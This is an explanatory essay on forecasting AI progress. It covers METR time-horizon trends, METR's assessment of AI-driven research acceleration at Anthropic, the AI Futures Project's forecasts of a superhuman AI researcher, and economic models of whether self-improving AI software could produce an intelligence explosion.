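Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, *t* / *h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

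Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons imply that *b* is about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. On a task of nearly ten hours, the model would succeed about 40% of the time.

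A 12-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a human 12 hours. The AI itself may need far less time.

### From twelve hours to a year of work

The original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to the set and removed some flawed ones. On the revised set, the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Tenfold growth implies a doubling about every three and a half months, so four months is a reasonable middle value.

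Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is roughly 167 hours and a year is roughly 2,000. Reaching a one-month horizon would therefore take log₂(167 / 12), or 3.8, doublings, and reaching a one-year horizon would take log₂(2,000 / 12), or 7.4. Multiplying each number by the doubling time and counting from February 2026 gives the date for each horizon.

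| Doubling time | 50% success on a month's work | 50% success on a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The starting point matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon in February was only six hours, every date moves later by one doubling time, between three and seven months. Switching from the fastest doubling time to the slowest delays the date when the horizon reaches a work-year by two and a half years.

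Requiring a higher success rate also makes the forecast dates later. The record for the 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, almost six doublings short of a work-month. At four months per doubling, AI would reach 80% success on a month's work in about April 2028, nearly a year after reaching 50%.

These rates may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget, as it could when its share was small. Even so, the post says the current pace suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

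Growth might instead speed up. Going from one-month to two-month projects may take fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour ones, since anyone who can plan and correct their own work for a month can probably do it for two. The AI Futures Project's model allows for later doublings to be easier than earlier ones.

### What time horizons leave out

METR has few very long tasks, and they are expensive to add because skilled people must be paid to spend days or weeks on each one. It considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A work-month is about ten times longer than that, and the extrapolation starts close to the 16-hour limit. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR's own update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty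 and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria fixed in advance, whereas a month in a real job usually includes finding out what the client wants, waiting for colleagues and changing the plan. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who take the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. In 2025, Second Thoughts argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The argument against those forecasts has since become much weaker, because it relied on a doubling time of seven months.

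Some evidence suggests that progress has accelerated mainly on the kinds of tasks that companies train for. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which could explain the difference. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before "reasoning" models appeared, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

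The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objects that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. Few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. At a 99% success rate, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 covers only tasks that take a human about seven seconds, though this figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the data.

One reply is that horizons have lengthened at the 80% standard too, so a demand for reliability delays the forecast without refuting the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes much of the growth to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. Where a computer can check the answer, a 50% success rate may also be enough. If attempts were independent, an AI with that rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Repeated attempts help with much of the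 coding in an AI company, where tests and experiments expose many failures, but not with medical or legal advice, where finding out which attempt was right may take as much skill as doing the work. Marcus' objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of AGI than against forecasts of an Automated Coder.

Longer horizons might also come partly from spending more on each attempt, a question that METR researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If costs rise as quickly as horizons, AI could become able to do a month's work long before it is economical to use it for that. METR now estimates an "expenditure horizon" to find where agents become more expensive than humans. Newer models may be cheaper to use. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer computing steps on average for similar performance.

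### METR's study of Anthropic

The pace of progress would change if AI began to do much of the research that improves AI. METR looked for this inside Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks before it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

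The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, adjusting for differences in the benchmarks' difficulty. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges, based partly on evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A doubling is remarkable because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Some input has to grow just to keep progress steady, and has to grow much faster to double the pace.

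METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious candidate, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits AI use as a cause, because progress sped up around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

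Anthropic staff gave far higher figures in informal polls on the company's messaging system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

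AI was still mainly an assistant, and METR found that it could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs of them. METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. If no bottleneck appears, better models could speed up the work further, although that depends on whether this feedback sustains itself.

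### Doubts about the doubling

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, thinks the benchmark scores show a smaller change. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Anthropic trained its Mythos model with a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump. Such a jump can make a trend line look steeper even if progress is no faster after it than before. For example, if an index that usually rises 14 points a year rises 27 in one year, its pace seems to be 1.9 times the usual rate. If seven of those points came from one unusually large training run, the remaining 20 are about 1.4 times the usual rise, which is also Ord's estimate.

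Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic let it publish, and METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. A second reply draws on three unreleased models that Anthropic trained after Mythos, between July and October. METR included them, which raised its estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos, but that the internal ones make that explanation untenable. Ord's objection still matters for the exact size of the acceleration, since the later models may also have benefited from the larger run.

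METR's estimate varies with the method too. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out near two. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its abilities, so that some of the apparent acceleration was the company catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure understates its progress.

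It is unclear whether Anthropic's recent doubling is typical of the industry. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it covers a period in which the industry was already moving quickly. But Epoch AI also found that the best public scores rose at a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. An industry-wide doubling should eventually appear in those scores, but companies test models internally for months before release, so it may not have had time to.

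METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or if AI progress has sped up less on work that is harder to check than on the benchmarks. It could be too low if growth has risen again very recently, or because the index sometimes understates practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

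Outsiders can't settle most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

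Anthropic has a formal reason to measure the acceleration of AI progress, because its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

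On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner sees no contradiction, because one statement concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The filing is some evidence that the people with the fullest data expect the acceleration to last. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much faster it expects them to make its research.

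### The AI Futures Project's model

To estimate a date for AGI from a faster pace of research, a forecaster needs an account of what research involves and how much of it AI can do. The AI Futures Project has built a model of this, whose inputs include the computing power and human labour available to an AI company. In the model, human and AI coders use the computing power to run experiments that lead to better methods for training AI. How much the experiments improve those methods depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Better training then produces AI that codes faster and chooses experiments better.

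The modellers use METR's time horizons to help date the first milestone, an Automated Coder (AC). They assume that an AC requires a horizon of a certain length and use the trend to estimate when AI will reach it. They then estimate how long AI will take to acquire the research taste of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and after that the wider abilities of TED-AI. Nobody knows the right value for most of these quantities, so each forecaster gives a range, and running the model many times with different values produces a spread of dates.

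The group's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. By December 2025, Lifland's median for an AC was mid-2032. In April 2026 the group estimated that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

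METR's study was the biggest reason for the November revision. Its central estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up research that much until five months later.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all progress comes from adding computing power, which AI assistants do not accelerate. Research, the other half, would have to go 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7. Experiments also need chips, so doubling the labour does not double the research. If research grows only as labour to the power of 0.4, labour would have to increase about ninefold. On these assumptions,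 the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported are not absurdly high for a company whose overall progress has doubled.

The group's own model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues are not sure why. One of their leading explanations is that the model may underestimate coding systems that fall just short of an AC. A model could make this mistake by assuming that AI helps little until it can do nearly all the coding, when a system that does most of it under supervision already saves researchers a great deal of time.

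Other forecasters made the same mistake. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. thezvi was not surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in September.

A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model may mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. METR's range for the whole acceleration goes down to 1.3, and AI would account for only part of that acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to revise their forecasts, but a forecaster who trusts the August model more than they do should revise less.

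### Seven calculations that point to 2027 or 2028

Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simpler methods. The table also gives two versions of their full model, from which they discarded runs that did not match METR's result.

| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its current pace |
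| Extend staff reports of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and grow exponentially |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The last levels are no harder to reach |
| Extend the growth in software-research speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding a larger speed-up |
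| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Full model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 | The surviving runs resemble reality |
| The same, keeping only runs that also had a 1.2-fold acceleration in May | Later than February 2027 | The May estimate is also right |

The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Several start from data about one company, and at least two use the staff reports that METR considers very weak evidence. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, the forecasts that use their reports are all too early. Most of the simple methods could also give dates that are too late, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work.

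Extending the trend in automation levels could give too early a date, because companies automate the easiest tasks first. Anthropic rated AI as leading almost none of its research work early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. Benjamin Todd extended the same data to near-full automation by the end of 2027, in a calculation thezvi quotes. The last tenth of the work could take longer than the first nine tenths if it includes deciding what to research and noticing when a result is wrong.

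The filtered model relies on its least typical runs. Even in the version that came closest, fewer than 4% of runs matched METR's result, and those runs tend to share extreme settings. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Both could be true, since a median researcher may not make such contributions alone either. But if AI's speed in fact came from large amounts of competent coding, and its judgement about research was still poor, the February date would be far too early.

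The date may depend less on the exact size of the acceleration than on how far AI still has to go. The September 2027 estimate puts SAR ten months after the forecast. If the recent pace were only 1.4 times the earlier rate, as Ord's argument suggests, rather than 1.9 times, SAR would take between 13 and 14 months and arrive around the turn of 2028. With no acceleration, it would take 19 months and arrive in mid-2028. All of these dates assume that AI is already close to the judgement of the best researchers, and benchmarks of well-specified tasks measure that judgement poorly. If the remaining distance is three times as great, SAR would arrive in the spring of 2029 even at the faster pace.

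The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic told investors in October that it had decided to delay training a new model by more than a month, and in late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more. A delay of that length at one company would barely change a forecast date in 2027, but a longer delay across the industry would push it back.

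## How long it might take to get from AGI to superintelligence

A Superhuman AI Researcher would be better than people at designing AI but would not yet be a superintelligence, which has to be far better than people at almost everything. The argument that superintelligence would quickly follow dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI itself.

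In his 2014 book, Bostrom sorted transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by speed. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. Governments could write new laws and treaties during a slow transition. In a moderate one, they would have to rely largely on existing institutions, and a fast one would end before most people had heard of it. Bostrom also suggested a rule of thumb that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve.

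Good considered the effort that would go into designing better machines but ignored how hard the improvements might be to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the intelligence explosion he described may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something other than intelligence runs short. Suppose an AI takes a year to design a successor that is 10% better, and the successor, although cleverer, needs two years to find the next 10%. Progress slows down even though each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would.

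### A model of software that improves itself

To find out which way it would go, economists have borrowed a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, while at λ = 0.5 it brings only 1.4 times as much, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the rate of progress from a given effort.

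Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, because every improvement then raises the growth rate. If r is less than 1, progress continues but slows.

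If, for example, β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes four months, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ (equal to r here) | Tenth doubling alone | Five doublings in all | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 months | 15 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 27 months | 81 months | Nearly 34 years |

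After five doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than a year apart, so someone watching the early stages would have trouble telling which one they were in. After twenty doublings, the fastest has taken less than two and a half years and the slowest a third of a century. At λ = 1.2, the total never exceeds 31 months for any number of doublings, because A reaches infinity at that point in the equation. No real software can do that, so the acceleration must eventually stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which nobody can improve more than twofold.

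Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, but that may amount to only a little over three years of progress at the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues use data in which a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. On that basis, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would add 45 points, and the best public scores have been rising by about 14 points a year. Their model estimates how fast AI would improve, but not how much it would have to improve to get from AGI to superintelligence. Nobody knows whether that gap is 20 points, 45 or 200.

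### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. When software is improving at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, using estimates of algorithmic progress, staff numbers and chips. That gives r ≈ 1, close to the dividing line.

The estimate depends heavily on which figure for software progress is used. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole training process, and of 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. If research effort grew threefold a year in every case, these figures would give values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. In the worked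 example above, ten doublings would take under eight months at the highest value and more than 45 years at the lowest.

Growth in research effort is just as uncertain, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI models for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this increase makes total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, either software must also be improving much faster or r is below 1.

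On fixed hardware, r may also be lower than in the historical data. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues find convincing, indicates that new algorithms have helped most in very large training runs. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on companies adding chips every year, in which case it would slow if they stopped.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a more favourable interpretation of the evidence and concludes that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. Because the data fall on both sides of 1, both this conclusion and the opposite one are defensible.

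### What could slow the transition down

**Experiments need chips.** AI researchers test most of their ideas by training small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If a company has chips for 100 experiments a week, going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 may achieve little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of chips would hold back progress in this way only if labour and compute are "gross complements", meaning roughly that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Better researchers may be able to make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully and choosing the right 100. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the prices of labour and compute to estimate how well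 one can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both, as an easy way to learn more.

The world's stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns money that can pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and three co-authors, includes both this economic feedback and the technological kind, and finds that they reinforce each other. But factories and power stations take years to build, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

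**The least automated step limits the rest.** *AI anxiety* reports that Jones compares the economy to pipes, where the narrowest one determines the flow. The same applies to a research project. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project goes only ten times as fast. Algorithms have bottlenecks too. If two processes each use half the computation in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the run still needs just over half the computation it did before.

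The reply is that AI will speed up the slowest step too, since a company has every reason to use its AI on whatever is holding it up. But AI would have to do this again at every new bottleneck, and the steps that take longest to speed up are likely to be those where nobody can check the answer quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on whatever AI does well and then stalls until AI learns to do the next thing. Such a spurt could be mistaken for an intelligence explosion for a year.

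**Training runs take time.** If it takes three months to train a model, a company can finish only four generations a year in sequence, however good its researchers are. Software that is eight times as efficient can train the same model in 11 days instead of 90, but a company that uses the gain to train faster can't also use it to train a better model. Some improvements don't require a new model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists better tools, better prompts and better ways of choosing among a model's answers, and cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that such additions were equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Training time makes Bostrom's fast transition, in hours or days, hard to believe, but it is much less of an obstacle to a transition that takes a year or two.

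**Some knowledge comes only from the physical world.** News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project spent only 4% of its money on the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists worked, and 80% on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Curing cancer likewise needs experiments on living bodies, which take years to respond. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist told Yascha Mounk that even if AI invented any number of cancer drugs, the trials and approvals would still take years.

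MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be slower in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics or computer science. But these examples are mostly about what a superintelligence could achieve in its first years. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so a company could build a superintelligence without first developing any new drugs. Superintelligence also includes judgement learned from slow and messy experience, such as running a hospital or winning a war, and the physical world could delay that part. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, argues that even an AI trained wholly inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of competing with it. Whether he is right depends on how well skills learned in simulations and on checkable problems carry over to other tasks.

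### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The simple model assumes that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply r by the rise in capability that better software brings and by the rise in research effort that better capability brings. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips. They put r at 1 and the rise in capability at 6.5 index points, so progress sustains itself only if one more index point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

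They then compared this threshold with the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly help engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities a little under 0.6. The true figure for that period is probably lower, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains and their labour is only one part of research.

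It has probably risen since then. In Anthropic's later poll, the reported gain doubled between two models released a few months apart. If those models were five index points apart (the real gap is not public), the doubling would work out to about 15% per point, which is right at the threshold. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, so the calculation mainly shows how easily the answer could change. Cunningham and colleagues say their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

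The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which would put it at only 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale above. He bases this partly on OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) was about 15 minutes. This horizon was no higher in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the best 80% horizon was around three hours. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared newer figures and found that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and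 41 times as long as Google's.

These data are a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats a benchmark horizon as the length of a real research task. They are weaker evidence that AI has not become more useful. Researchers choose which tasks to give a model, and as models improve they probably give them harder 15-minute tasks, so the measured horizon could stay flat while the models got much better. A researcher may also step in to save time, even when the model would have succeeded alone. Still, an AI that needs human help on one short task in seven is far from running a research programme by itself, and Naam notes that Anthropic reported no research tasks that AI completed with full autonomy.

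Garicano and his fellow economist Alex Imas look at spending and find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They are very likely right, since economists have found the same in industries from farming to semiconductors. But in the growth model, this shows only that β is above zero. An explosion requires λ to be larger than β, so it could happen even if ideas get harder to find every year, as long as AI gets better at finding them even faster.

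Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks it will. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to OpenAI's claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that in both fields an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that a lot of progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas nobody had combined. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and runs around the clock, so one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

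Adding more AI researchers is different from making each one think faster. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem in parallel. He found that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains. If he is right, λ is low for extra copies, and a million AI researchers might not be much better than a thousand, though he acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like. His finding mostly doesn't apply to the faster thinking that Patel describes, because one researcher working ten times as fast doesn't duplicate anybody's work. But that researcher would spend much of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

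MacAskill and Moorhouse make a different argument, which does not need r to be above 1. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast, because each year training compute grows about 4.5-fold and training algorithms become about three times as efficient, with further gains after training. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI's share rivals that of humans, the total begins to grow at something like AI's pace. They therefore expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

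This argument can succeed where Good's fails. When growth is steady, software improves at r times the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows tenfold a year and r is only 0.5, software still becomes about three times as efficient every year (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). Both sides agree that progress that relies on outside inputs stops accelerating when companies can no longer add chips. Basil Halperin worked with Davidson on the paper about explosive growth and with Cunningham on the one that finds the feedback still too weak, and the two papers use closely related mathematics. In the version with economic feedback, the strengths of the loops add together, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would need about 0.4 more from money, chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

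A self-sustaining acceleration might also be confined to what AI companies can measure. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI with superhuman abilities in mathematics and coding would easily learn everything else. He suspects that people are clever mostly because they have better brain hardware, rather than because they have a few general tricks that an AI could discover and apply to any job. He is also sceptical of METR's finding about Anthropic. He says that AI has made little headway in most other jobs and that the revenue of AI companies has levelled off.

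The narrow scenario seems the strongest argument against a quick transition, because it fits nearly all the evidence on both sides. It explains how AI can solve famous mathematical problems and still need help with routine research. But AI may not stay narrow, because a system that excels only at improving algorithms might find one that learns from very few examples, as people do. That discovery would help with medical and legal work as much as with coding.

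The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his site, calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that it matters as much as people think. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* he claims that machines smarter than people are already here and that daily life has hardly changed. The first claim is premature by the field's definition of superintelligence, because today's systems are not far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. It is harder to dismiss his expectation that the AI of 2040 will look godlike even if progress only continues at its present steady pace.

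### Forecasts of superintelligence

Most forecasts give a date for superintelligence, which depends on both when AGI arrives and how long the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes. Two people can predict the same year even if one expects AGI soon and a slow transition, while the other expects AGI later, followed by an intelligence explosion.

Metaculus asks forecasters for this interval, but measures it from the arrival of "weakly general" AI, which is defined by tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. Suppose a system passes those tests in 2027, another meets the Forecasting Research Institute's much harder standard for AGI in 2034, and superintelligence follows in 2035. The interval would be eight years if measured from weakly general AI, but one year if measured from the harder standard. When a forum user asked Buck Shlegeris to answer the Metaculus question,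 he declined, partly because his answer might depend on fine details of the wording. He said his view of the interval was close to what the AI Futures Project's model predicts.

That model's forecasts have changed greatly over time. In *AI 2027*, AGI and superintelligence both arrive during 2027. The December 2025 version, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), put an Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, after taking fuller account of shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Its date for superintelligence was about six and a half years later than the one in *AI 2027*. About four of those years came from a later start and the rest from a longer interval between the start and superintelligence. The comparison is loose, because *AI 2027* was a story about one possible future and the later dates are typical values from many runs of a model.

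Those dates were very uncertain. Lifland's forecast at the time did not reach a 90% chance of an Automated Coder until 2085. In the model, superintelligence cannot come before an Automated Coder, so he could not consistently have been 90% sure of superintelligence by any earlier date.

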